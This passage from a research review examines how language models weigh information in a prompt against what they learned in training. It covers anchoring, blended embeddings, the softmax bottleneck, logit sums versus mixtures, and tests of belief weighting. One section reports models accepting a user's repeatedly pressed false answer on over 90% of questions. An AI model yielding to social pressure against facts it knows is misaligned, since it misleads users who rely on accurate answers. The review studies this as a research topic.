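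These were not knowledge conflicts either, because Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models didn't know the answers to, and the prompt never presented the anchor as the answer. A second part of the experiment used irrelevant statements as anchors, such as the number on which a slot machine stopped, and GPT-4o showed a clear effect on only 12.8% of questions.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, created anchors by multiplying or dividing the true value by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to a random generator and others to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated a similar index from the logarithms of the answers, so that a doubling and a halving count equally.

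When the prompt described the anchors as random, the index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen nearly copied the anchors, since its estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one, and the high anchor was itself 2.25 times the low one. The estimates from gpt-oss-120b were typically only about 3% higher after the high anchor, so it nearly ignored the anchors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

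Intermediate values appeared when Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. Qwen's index fell to 0.34, and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20. But a program averaged the estimates after the model replied. A list with some estimates near the anchor and others far from it would produce an intermediate result even if no single estimate was intermediate.

GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave so many of the true values in a preliminary round that Jhang removed them from the formal anchoring tests. This fits earlier work summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), in which confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while unsure models remained susceptible even when they were right. Partial shifts are thus most likely where the model has no firm answer from memory. A test on well-known dates, with the false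 date stated outright, could give quite different results.

Models differ widely in other experiments too. In a pricing scenario from *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the index was about 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while the remaining models gave identical answers on every run, regardless of the anchor.

It is unclear whether reasoning at length reduces anchoring. Huang and colleagues found the weakest anchoring in their two reasoning models, but those models also differed from the others in size and training. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) varied how much the same models could reason and found no reliable reduction in bias. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but with so few scenarios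 the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Kraishan's scores compare averages of ten replies, so they too could reflect either small shifts in every reply or large shifts in a few.

The probabilities of the candidate numbers would be more informative. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured them in six open models and found that anchors mostly shifted the distribution towards the anchor value, by amounts that varied greatly between models. For a knowledge conflict, one would plot this distribution for a single question. Two peaks at 1975 and 1987 would mean that the model split probability between the answers from context and memory, while one peak near 1981 would mean that it favoured an answer in between.

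### Blending two words

Researchers can also look for compromise by giving a model an input that lies between two words. A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a researcher can take a weighted average of two embeddings and insert the result where a word would go. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, did this with 1,000 pairs of words, using weights that ranged from all of one word to all of the other. One question was whether something was big or small, with a blend of "whale" and "atom" filling the gap.

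Backour scored how faithfully each model's internal activity followed the weights. A score of 1 means the activity moved in exact proportion to the weights, and a score of 0 means it jumped from one word to the other at the halfway point. Backour compared each model with five copies that had the same structure but random, untrained parameters.

| Model | Score after training | Mean score of untrained copies |
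|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

The blends collapsed more in trained models than in untrained ones, and more in large models than in small ones. In Qwen3.5-4B they collapsed gradually, with the score falling from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.33 at the last.

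These scores describe internal activity, but a smaller test with three words measured answer probabilities. Backour blended words with obvious colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked for the colour. A faithful response would give red 50%, green 25% and blue 25%. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, red received 99.5%. Nearly all of the 325 blends Backour tried in two models produced one almost pure colour, with narrow boundaries where the answer changed.

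The softmax is part of the reason. Suppose the log-odds between two answers are 6 when the model sees the first word and −6 when it sees the second. Even if the model carried a 60–40 blend of the two words intact through all its layers, the blended log-odds would be 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, which gives a share of 0.77, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 0.60. Only blends between about 47% and 53% would produce a share between 0.4 and 0.6.

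The effect compounds in experimental systems that feed a blend back in as the next input instead of choosing one token. With the same log-odds at every step, the share would go from 0.60 to 0.77, then 0.96, then 0.996. Backour proves that a small lead grows this way when half the difference between the two log-odds (6 in this example) stays above 2 and neither answer has an overall advantage. Below 2, every blend drifts towards 0.5, so a 70–30 blend and a 30–70 blend end up looking the same. In the measured models, the value was mostly above 2. Ordinary text generation does not have this loop, because the program picks one token before the model continues.

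These results bear only indirectly on ordinary conflicts. No real word has an embedding halfway between "whale" and "atom", so such an input never appeared in training, and the model's response may reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs more than how it handles competing evidence. In a knowledge conflict, every word in the prompt is ordinary. London comes from the text and Warsaw from the weights, so the model doesn't have to hold both in a single blended vector. Backour acknowledges that blended embeddings may not capture every way a model could keep several possibilities open.

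The experiment shows that a gradual change in a model's input can produce an abrupt change in its output. It also suggests one reason intermediate splits might be uncommon. If a model adds the logits from context and memory, and each source strongly favours its own answer, the two must be almost exactly balanced to produce a share near 0.5. That would fit Xie and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 7B usually gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.95, though other explanations would fit it too.

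### One output vector, several peaks

Some distributions may be impossible for a model to produce at all. At each step, a language model summarises everything it has computed in one vector, h. The logit of a word x is the dot product of h with that word's output vector:

z(x) = h · w(x)

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if these vectors have too few dimensions to represent the variety of distributions in natural language, the model must get at least one distribution wrong. This constraint became known as the softmax bottleneck.

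Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, applied the idea to distributions with several peaks. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) illustrates their argument with the words king, queen, man and woman, whose vectors form a parallelogram. If it is exact,

w(king) + w(woman) = w(queen) + w(man)

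Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives the same equation for the logits, whatever h is. After the softmax, it follows that

P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

Suppose that a text calls for either "king" or "woman", with equal probability. The model can't give each of them 0.5, because "queen" and "man" would also need probabilities whose product is 0.25, and no probability is left for them. It can give "king" and "woman" at most 0.25 each, with "queen" and "man" also at 0.25 each.

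The bottleneck is much less restrictive for two given answers. The log-odds of London over Warsaw are h · [w(London) − w(Warsaw)]. If the two words have different output vectors, then for any log-odds value there is an h that produces it, so any context share between 0 and 1 is possible. The bottleneck therefore can't explain why a model concentrates its probability on one of the two answers instead of dividing it evenly.

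The positions of the output vectors can limit the combined probability of the two competing answers. If a third city's vector lay exactly halfway between those of London and Warsaw, its logit would always be the average of theirs. When London and Warsaw were tied, all three cities would be equally probable, so London and Warsaw together could have a probability of at most two thirds. The context share would still be 0.50. A third city's vector is unlikely to lie exactly halfway between those of two arbitrary cities, since the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

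Numbers are a more plausible case. If a model had a single token for each year and the years' output vectors were evenly spaced in order along a straight line, 1981 would be halfway between 1975 and 1987. The model then couldn't give both of those years a high probability without also giving 1981 a high one. Some in-between answers might come from this arrangement, even if the rest of the model had kept the two sources separate. Testing the same pair of numbers written as digits and as words would help show whether the arrangement matters, because the output vectors would differ while the quantities stayed the same.

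## Whether a pattern of probabilities shows competing processes

It is natural to picture a knowledge conflict as a contest, in which one process inside the model reads London from the prompt, another recalls Warsaw, and the stronger one wins. The argument for this picture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a knowledge conflict, the context answer and the memory answer both receive probability.
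2. A model can give probability to two answers only if a separate process supports each.
3. The two processes oppose each other, because whatever helps one answer hurts the other.
4. So the model contains a competition between reading and recall.

The conclusion may be true, but the output probabilities can't establish it, because models without any such competition could produce the same ones.

### What the premises assume

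Both answers always receive some probability, because the softmax never gives a token exactly 0. A split between them can therefore be evidence of competing processes only if both receive a lot, and that may be rare. In Xie and colleagues' samples, Llama 2 7B usually gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.95. Two clusters of questions, one following the context and the other following memory, wouldn't be evidence of competing processes either, because a single bell curve of log-odds can produce both clusters.

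A better argument for two processes is that the model needs two sources of information to produce both answers. It can get London as an answer only from the prompt, and Warsaw only from the geography it learned in training.

But a single process can use two sources. A doctor's risk score may add points for a patient's age and blood pressure in a single calculation. Two answers can also come from one source. After "The coin landed on", a model may divide its probability between "heads" and "tails", both learned from the same kind of text. The parts of a model that handle context and memory may also overlap. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that two of the four leading "context heads" (attention heads that seem to promote the context answer) in one type of conflict acted as "memory heads" in another.

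Changes that make London more probable usually make Warsaw less probable, partly because probabilities must sum to 1. This can look like opposition even when nothing has lowered Warsaw's logit. Suppose that London and Warsaw each have a logit of 5 and hold all the probability between them, so each has a probability of 0.50. If London's logit rises to 7, Warsaw's probability falls to 0.12, though its own logit is still 5.

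Comparing Warsaw with an uninvolved city, such as Kraków, can help distinguish crowding out from suppression. The ratio of Warsaw's probability to Kraków's depends only on their own logits, not on London's. If Warsaw is 90 times as probable as Kraków both with and without the false statement, London has only crowded it out. If the ratio falls to 10, the statement has probably weakened the support for Warsaw itself. Checking several other cities would guard against the possibility that the statement happened to favour Kraków. Even then, a single process could be responsible, if the statement made it rely less on what the model had learned about Poland.

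### Mixtures, sums and single functions

A model could arrive at its division between London and Warsaw in at least three ways. In a mixture, one part of the model produces a complete probability distribution by copying from the prompt, another part produces one by recall, and the model takes a weighted average:

P(a) = w × P_copy(a) + (1 − w) × P_recall(a)

Here a is an answer and w is the weight on copying. In a sum of logits, each source adds to or subtracts from the score of every answer, and the softmax comes afterwards:

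z(a) = z_context(a) + z_memory(a)

The network computes z(a) from the whole prompt with a single learned function, and no part of the calculation is specific to context or to memory.

Some systems are mixtures by design. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes one, a pointer-generator network that summarises news articles. For each word of the summary, the network computes one distribution over its vocabulary and another over the words of the article, then averages the two using a weight computed from its current internal state. An earlier design made generated and copied words compete through a shared softmax. See and colleagues preferred an explicit weight because it can raise or lower the probability of all the copied words at once.

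An explicit weight is also easy to record. When the network wrote summaries, the weight on generating averaged 0.17, so it mostly copied. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, tracked the weight word by word and found an average of 0.20 overall but 0.92 for the punctuation that ends sentences. The weight on generating tended to be higher when the generating distribution was more certain (the correlation between the weight and that distribution's entropy was −0.47). When Wilber and colleagues overrode the weight to make the network generate more, it produced only simple paraphrases and made factual errors.

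Even in this network, the two parts don't correspond neatly to context and memory. The generating part also uses the source text, because its distribution depends partly on a vector that summarises the article.

The kNN language model, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, uses a fixed weight instead. It stores many passages, each with the word that followed it. To predict a word, it finds the 1,024 stored passages most similar to the current text and turns their next words into a distribution that favours the closest matches. It then takes a weighted average of this distribution and an ordinary language model's prediction. The best weight on the stored passages was 0.25 for Wikipedia articles and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books.

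This lookup improved predictions even when the stored passages were the model's own training data. In that case, both parts of the mixture drew on the same text, so finding a mixture inside a model wouldn't show that one part came from context and the other from memory.

If the stored passages have a fixed weight of 0.25, they can contribute at most 0.25 to a word's probability, however strongly they agree. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) notes that varying the weight from token to token would be better.

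Mixtures and sums also differ in how they treat an answer that neither source favours. Suppose that copying gives London 0.90, Kraków 0.09 and Warsaw 0.01, while recall gives Warsaw 0.90, Kraków 0.09 and London 0.01. An even mixture gives London and Warsaw 0.455 each and leaves Kraków at 0.09. Adding the logits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to total 1, which gives London and Warsaw 0.345 each and Kraków 0.31. Kraków gains because it gets 0.09 from both sources, while London and Warsaw each get only 0.01 from one of them. If the answers were years, a sum could favour a year between the copied one and the recalled one for the same reason.

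Researchers would need to know both distributions to use this difference as a test. They can estimate the distribution for recalling by asking the question without context. They might approximate the distribution for copying by giving the model a false statement about an invented country, but only if the model copies in the same way when it has no memory that contradicts the statement.

### One share, several explanations

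These arrangements are even harder to tell apart when London and Warsaw hold all the probability. Suppose the context share is 0.50. A mixture can produce this by giving equal weight to a copying distribution with a share of 0.98 and a recalling distribution with a share of 0.02. A sum of logits can produce it if the context contributes +4 to the log-odds and memory contributes −4. A single function may have learned log-odds of 0 for prompts like this one, perhaps because similar passages in its training text continued each way equally often.

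Suppose a more persuasive statement adds 2 to the log-odds of London, or makes a mixture put more weight on copying.

| Arrangement | What changes | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with equal, fixed weights | log-odds of the copying part, from 4 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mixture with a weight that can move | weight on copying, from 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Sum of logits | contribution of the context, from 4 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
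| Single function | learned log-odds, from 0 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The fixed mixture hardly changes because its copying part already gave London almost all of its probability. Raising that probability from 0.98 to nearly 1 adds about one percentage point to the average. In the sum, the same increase raises the total from 0 to 2.

A rise to 0.88 would therefore rule out this fixed mixture but not mixtures in general, because changing the weight on copying to 0.90 gives 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02, which is also about 0.88. The weight could realistically change, since the pointer-generator network computes a new one for every word.

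A mixture does have a ceiling, because it can't give London a higher probability than its copying part does. If the copying part gives London 0.98, no weight will raise the total to 0.99, while a sum of logits reaches 0.99 once the log-odds are about 4.6. But the ceiling is useful only if we know where it is, and we are unlikely to notice one as high as 0.9999.

A sum also doesn't show how strong its parts are. Log-odds of 0 could be 4 − 4, 1 − 1, or 0 with no opposing contributions. Halving the context's contribution would lower the share to 0.12 in the 4 − 4 case and 0.38 in the 1 − 1 case, but leave it at 0.50 in the third. That experiment requires changing the model's internal activity.

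Removing the false statement shows how much memory and the statement each contribute only if memory contributes as much with the statement present as without it. If the bare question gives log-odds of −4 and the statement brings them to 0, memory appears to contribute −4 and the statement +4. But a model might recall Warsaw strongly when asked the bare question and hardly retrieve it when the prompt already supplies an answer. In that case, both contributions would be weaker than the comparison suggests.

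### Controlling the balance from outside

CK-PLUG, a method for adjusting how much a model relies on documents, performs this subtraction. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, run the model with and without the document at each step. They treat the log-probabilities without the document as memory's contribution, and the difference between the two runs as the context's contribution. A setting called α then determines how much each one counts. For two answers, the result is

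new log-odds = α × m + (1 − α) × (d − m)

where m is the log-odds without the document and d is the log-odds with it. Bi and colleagues describe the step as blending two probability distributions, but the formula adds log-probabilities before the softmax, so it is a sum of logits and not a mixture.

Suppose again that m is −4 and d is 0. Setting α to 0 gives log-odds of +4 and a share of 0.98, and setting it to 1 gives −4 and 0.02. The +4 is only the difference between two outputs, and the same subtraction would give +4 for a network that computed a single function of the whole prompt. These results therefore don't show that CK-PLUG has uncovered two strong opposing forces.

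At α = 0.5, the two m terms cancel and leave half of d, which is the model's ordinary log-odds at a temperature of 2. The results at this setting were mostly close to those of the unmodified models, which Bi and colleagues interpret as the method balancing the two kinds of knowledge. A simpler explanation is that halving the log-odds never changes which answer is ahead. The larger differences, such as the fall in Llama 2 7B's memorization ratio from 50.2% to 41.4%, may come from other parts of the procedure, which also restricts the words the model can choose from.

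CK-PLUG works well as a means of control. On Natural Questions with edited passages, Llama 3 8B's memorization ratio was 43.5% without the method, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. (The abstract of *Parameters vs. Context* gives 42.1% as the baseline, but this is the figure for α = 0.5.) As α increased, the average probability of the memory answer rose and that of the context answer fell. The researchers produced this pattern, which looks like competition between two processes, by changing only α, a number outside the network.

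CK-PLUG adjusts a token only when adding the document raises the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which Bi and colleagues take as a sign of conflict. With this restriction, 75% of Llama 2 7B's replies at α = 0 contained one of the two answers, compared with 31% when the method adjusted every token.

Higher entropy is weak evidence of competing processes, because a single process that spreads probability more evenly when given contrary evidence would also produce it. Entropy can also stay the same when context and memory conflict. This happens if a model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.99 without the document and London 0.99 with it, and divides the remaining 0.01 in the same way.

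### Varying answers and written reasoning

With the same weights and prompt, a language model computes the same logits on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. It then draws a token at random from the probabilities those logits give. If the model answers London in 50 of 100 samples and Warsaw in the other 50, the variation comes from this random draw, not from two processes racing and a different one finishing first each time.

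See and colleagues' network combines two distributions over words, using a weight they describe as a soft switch between generating a word and copying one. A program could use the weight to choose one part of the network at random, then draw a word from that part's distribution. It could also use the weight to average the two distributions, then draw a word from the result. A given word is equally likely under either procedure, so even in a network built as a mixture, samples can't show whether the parts take turns.

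Written reasoning complicates this, because each token that the model samples becomes part of the prompt for the next step. Suppose that half the sampled reasoning texts accept the passage about London and half reject it as a mistake. When the model comes to give its answer, the context share may be 0.98 after a text that accepts the passage and 0.02 after one that rejects it. Across all samples, the probability of London is

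P(London) = Σ_r P(r) × P(London | r)

where r is a reasoning text. This is a true mixture. The overall share is 0.50, although the model is almost certain of its answer at the end of every text.

A chance choice early in the reasoning can therefore decide the answer. But the same network wrote all the reasoning texts, so a mix of answers across them doesn't show that it contains separate processes for reading and recall. Researchers could save each text and measure the context share immediately after it, to see how the model splits probability when it answers. This check would help explain the KScope results, because those models reasoned briefly before each of their 100 answers. Two leading answers could mean that the model split its probability between them at the end of each text, or that it strongly favored different answers after different texts.

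### What several conditions can rule out

Psychologists have debated a similar inference about people. Dual-process theories of reasoning distinguish a fast, intuitive process from a slower, deliberate one. The opposing view is that a single process could explain the same judgments. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* considers both possibilities for people's judgments of whether arguments are logical and whether they are believable. The single process might be an assessment of how strong an argument seems.

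Researchers have often based the case for two processes on dissociations, in which a change affects performance on one task but not on another. Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, argued that this reasoning is flawed because a single process can produce an apparent dissociation if performance on one task is already near its limit. Context shares have the same problem. An increase in log-odds that greatly raises a share of 0.50 hardly changes a share of 0.98, so it could seem to affect only one of the questions.

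Newell and Dunn recommended state-trace analysis, which plots one measure against another over a range of conditions. If only one underlying quantity varies, and both measures increase with it, all the points must lie on one rising curve. If a point is further from that curve than measurement error can explain, at least two quantities have varied. Only the order of the results matters, so the conclusion is the same for shares as for log-odds. This is an advantage over the tests for two peaks, whose results can depend on which scale is used.

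The probabilities of London and Warsaw would be a poor pair of measures, because if they add up to 1, the points must fall on a line whatever the model does. The log-odds for two groups of countries would work better. In the example below, the context adds c to the log-odds, and memory subtracts m, or 2m for famous countries.

| Condition | c | m | Log-odds, famous countries (c − 2m) | Log-odds, obscure countries (c − m) |
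|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false statement | 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Repeated false statement | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One statement, different question wording | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Repeating the statement raises both measures, so a single quantity, such as the model's general tendency to follow the context, could explain both increases. But compared with the original wording, the different wording raises the log-odds for famous countries and lowers them for obscure ones, which no single quantity that moves both measures in the same direction can explain.

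One condition alone could not have ruled out the single quantity, because some value of it would always give a share of 0.50. The experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues come close to the design needed. Combining their five question wordings with their ten groups of countries would give five points for any pair of groups, and repeating the false statement would add more.

However, Ashby and Bamber (2022) argue in *State trace analysis* that the method can't show how many systems produced the quantities it counts, although they call it the best available way to measure how many quantities vary. Bamber introduced the method in 1979. They give the example of a cannonball. Experimenters vary the angle of the barrel, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball, and record how high the ball goes, how long it stays in the air and how far it travels. Two quantities are enough to describe all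 the results.

Ashby and Bamber then imagine three people who are asked how many processes are involved. One says there is a single process, because Newton's laws explain the whole flight. Another counts two, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. The third also counts two, but means the vertical motion, which gravity affects, and the horizontal motion, which it doesn't. They agree about the physics and differ only about what to call a process. People could disagree in the same way about whether a language model has separate processes for reading and recall unless they first define "process."

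Drawing on research into memory, Ashby and Bamber propose that two tasks depend on a single system if any change that affects performance on one also affects the other, and on multiple systems if some changes affect only one. They show that even with this definition, the plots can't generally distinguish one system from several. They also point out that a single quantity can produce a curve that rises and then falls, if performance on one task is best at an intermediate value. In the example with famous and obscure countries, the different wording is therefore evidence for a second quantity only if both measures can be relied on to rise with the first.

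Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, trained a small neural network to predict two kinds of sequence. They ran it at a low and a high learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each error, and plotted its performance on one kind of sequence against the other as training went on. The two learning rates gave separate curves, although there was only one network. A researcher who took separate curves as a sign of separate systems would therefore have been wrong, but could have correctly inferred that two quantities had varied, in this case the amount of training and the learning rate.

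The opposite mistake, missing separate contributions that do exist, is also possible. If memory counted equally for famous and obscure countries, both measures in the example would equal c − m, and every condition would fall on one line even though context and memory contributed separately.

### Competition as the simplest explanation

Someone who believes in competition could accept all these objections and still argue that competition is the simplest explanation. Repetition and fluent passages tend to favour the context, while familiar facts favour memory, and two opposing contributions explain this pattern simply. A single learned function can fit any results, so saying that the model has learned one explains very little.

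This reply is weak for a single prompt. If the share is 0.50, log-odds of 0 describe it with one number, while 4 − 4 uses two numbers that the data can't determine. The balance changes with many prompts. Suppose that researchers combine ten questions with ten contexts and measure the log-odds for all 100 combinations. An account with opposing contributions needs only 20 numbers to predict them, a memory strength for each question and a context strength for each context:

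log-odds = context strength − memory strength

This account can be tested. Suppose that a single false sentence gives log-odds of −2 for Poland and 1 for Mali, and that a longer passage raises the log-odds for Poland to 1. That is an increase of 3, so the longer passage should also raise the log-odds for Mali by 3, to 4. If they rise only to 1.5, the two contributions are not additive, and the account needs further terms. Researchers could fit the 20 numbers to some of the combinations and test them on the rest.

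If the predictions held up, they would be good evidence that context and memory make separable contributions to the output, but they would not show whether two mechanisms make those contributions. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the starting odds and the evidence are also added together, but as steps in a single inference. Calling this a competition is reasonable if the word means only that two terms in a sum have opposite signs. The stronger claim is that one part of the network promotes London while another promotes Warsaw. If that is true, disabling one part should weaken the answer it promotes and leave support for the other intact.

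## What follow-up evidence and changed questions reveal

A context share shows only how a model would answer the current prompt. Researchers can add evidence to the prompt to test how easily the answer changes, or change the question at the end to test whether naming a source changes it. Neither test requires looking inside the model.

### Equal predictions, different futures

Coin tosses make it easy to separate a prediction from the evidence behind it. Suppose that someone starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability they should give to heads on the next toss is

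p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a predicted probability of 0.50 for heads. If the next toss lands heads, the prediction should rise to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is the model's current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The researchers measured both in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, using six ways of giving a model a belief about a coin. The prompt could contain a full record of the tosses, a summary of the counts, a source's claim about the probability of heads, or an instruction to assume a probability. In some models, the researchers also steered the internal activity or copied part of it from a prompt with a longer record. They then added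 the same new tosses to each prompt, usually 16, with either 25% or 75% heads.

To calculate the weight, they fitted the model's answers after the new tosses to

p = c + a × π + S × κ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ is the proportion in the new tosses. The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, S measures how strongly the new tosses affect the answer, and c is a constant. With m new tosses, the weight is

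w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. If a model's slopes were instead a = 0.5 and S = 0.4, w would be 20, and the model would weight the 64 old tosses as if there were only 20.

Across the nine models, 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when presented as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. An ideal observer would give them a weight of 64 in every case. The table shows the weights for five of the larger models when asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss.

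| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The results depended on the question as well as the form of the evidence. When a source told Llama-3.1-8B the probability of heads, 16 new tosses did not change its answer about the next 100 tosses, but they did change its answer about the next toss, with a weight of 54.

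Li and colleagues ran a more direct test, without fitted slopes, on six of the models. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then followed both with the same new tosses. Qwen3-8B's estimate was higher when the new tosses were mostly heads than when they were mostly tails, by 0.26 with a summary but only 0.12 with a record. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 0.04 with a summary and 0.11 with a record. An ideal observer's estimates would differ by about 0.10. Only Qwen3-32B responded equally to summaries and records.

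A model can therefore give the same probabilities in two different states, if its state includes everything that affects how it will respond to further text. The amount of evidence can't explain the difference here, because a record of 64 tosses and a summary of them contain the same evidence about the coin.

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of the evidence and re-estimate its weight from the text each time they reread it. Results from three models that reasoned in writing before answering support this. These models wrote down the counts and added the new tosses to them, and 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. In 179 of the 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the result, its answer matched the count it had written.

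The steering results fit the proposal less well. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, a single dose of steering could produce the same prediction as a real record, but 16 new tosses removed most of its effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of steering lasted at least as well as a real record's. Li and colleagues had also committed to seven predictions before running three larger models. Of the 21 resulting checks, 8 succeeded, 6 failed and 7 could not be evaluated.

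Recent commercial models did better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both records and summaries a weight between 58 and 66, though Claude nearly always reasoned before answering. GPT-6 Sol gave records a weight of about 70 but summaries only 39 to 49.

### From coins to capitals

An ideal observer's prediction for a coin flip can be the same after few flips or many, but new flips will change it less after many, because the unknown quantity is a rate. When the question is instead whether London or Warsaw is the capital of Poland, Bayes' rule adds the strength of each new report to the current log-odds, regardless of how those log-odds came about. Suppose London's share is 0.50 and a new report is four times as likely to appear if London is the capital as if Warsaw is. London's share should rise to 0.80, whether it started at 0.50 because of one weak source or ten strong ones on each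 side.

If two prompts start with equal shares and the same report shifts those shares by different amounts, the amount of earlier evidence doesn't justify the difference. Doubts about the source could, since a reader who has caught a source in one error should give its next report less weight. Otherwise, the difference comes from how the model processes the prompts.

Weight is also harder to interpret for a stored fact. Li and colleagues knew that each belief was based on 64 tosses, but nobody knows how much evidence a model's answer of Warsaw is based on. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) points out that studies of knowledge conflicts estimate the model's prior belief, whereas an experimenter can set it in an artificial task. One could still count the reports needed to change the answer, but the count would depend on how persuasive the reports were.

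The idea that models reread their evidence doesn't carry over directly either, because the prompt contains no text supporting Warsaw. The model's weights take part in every prediction, so memory might behave more like steering applied throughout, which shifted the log-odds by an amount that new evidence didn't remove. Li and colleagues didn't test stored facts, but they suggest fine-tuning two models to the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then comparing how quickly contrary evidence changes each one's prediction.

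In conversations about real facts, models that give context answers at similar rates can later behave very differently. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, a user repeatedly pressed models to accept a false answer to questions the models had first answered correctly in two wordings. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters accepted the false answer on 92.5% of its questions, and Llama 3.2 3B on 95.8%. The researchers then asked each model, in the same conversation, to answer from its own knowledge. DeepSeek returned to the right answer in all 62 cases, and Llama in only 24 of 300. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions were different.

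A follow-up with Llama kept the final question the same and changed the earlier conversation. The model answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases after the full conversation and in 42 after a neutral one, so the false claims had not made the facts inaccessible. Removing the false claims but keeping the model's original correct answer produced only 23 correct replies. The model may have taken the final question's instruction to disregard any prior claims too literally, since the only claim left was its own. Requests for a model's own knowledge can evidently fail for reasons unrelated to the conflict between context and memory.

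### Asking for one source at a time

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) kept the conflict the same and varied the task. In one example, a model's answer from memory is that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, but a passage states that many work in fields such as IT and medicine. One task was to copy the sentence that answers the question, which requires no knowledge. The others were to answer only from the passage, to ignore the passage and answer from memory, and to combine the model's own knowledge with the passage. The paper also paired each task with a passage that agreed with the model's answer.

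The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model accepted it and rejected the alternative under several wordings. Each cell below gives the open models' score with an agreeing passage, then with a plausible conflicting one. The copying scores measure overlap with the correct sentence, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

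| Model | Copy a sentence | Answer from the passage only | Answer from memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77, 77 | 65, 29 | 63, 18 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54, 66 | 57, 49 | 56, 12 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67, 67 | 26, 16 | 58, 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75, 71 | 79, 47 | 83, 49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78, 80 | 87, 70 | 77, 26 |

Conflict made little consistent difference to copying. But when the task was to use only the passage or only memory, every model did worse if the two disagreed, so the source it was supposed to ignore still affected its answer. Jeripity Venkata's experiments support this, since asking for the model's own knowledge reduced the context rate only to between 6% and 71%.

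The table probably overstates the harm from conflicting passages. Every prompt behind these scores included a passage, so part of each drop may come from the agreeing passage raising the first score, not from the conflicting passage lowering the second. Some of the beliefs may also have been weak. Sun and colleagues took the plausible conflicting answers from question sets that accept more than one answer, so a model could have learned both in training. This might help explain why GPT-5.2's score on the memory task fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible conflicting passage but only to 71.8% with an implausible one.

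More forceful instructions did not remove the effect. They raised Mistral-7B's score on the memory task from 47% to 55% with agreeing passages and from 15% to 23% with plausible conflicting ones, so the gap stayed almost the same.

These results rule out a perfect switch, in which the instruction selects one source and shuts out the other. They don't show that a second process leaked into the answer, because a single calculation over the whole prompt could produce the same results by treating the instruction as one more input. Suppose that a passage adds 4 to the log-odds of the context answer and the instruction to ignore it subtracts 3, for a net increase of 1. A leaky switch that blocks three quarters of the passage's influence would also leave an increase of 1.

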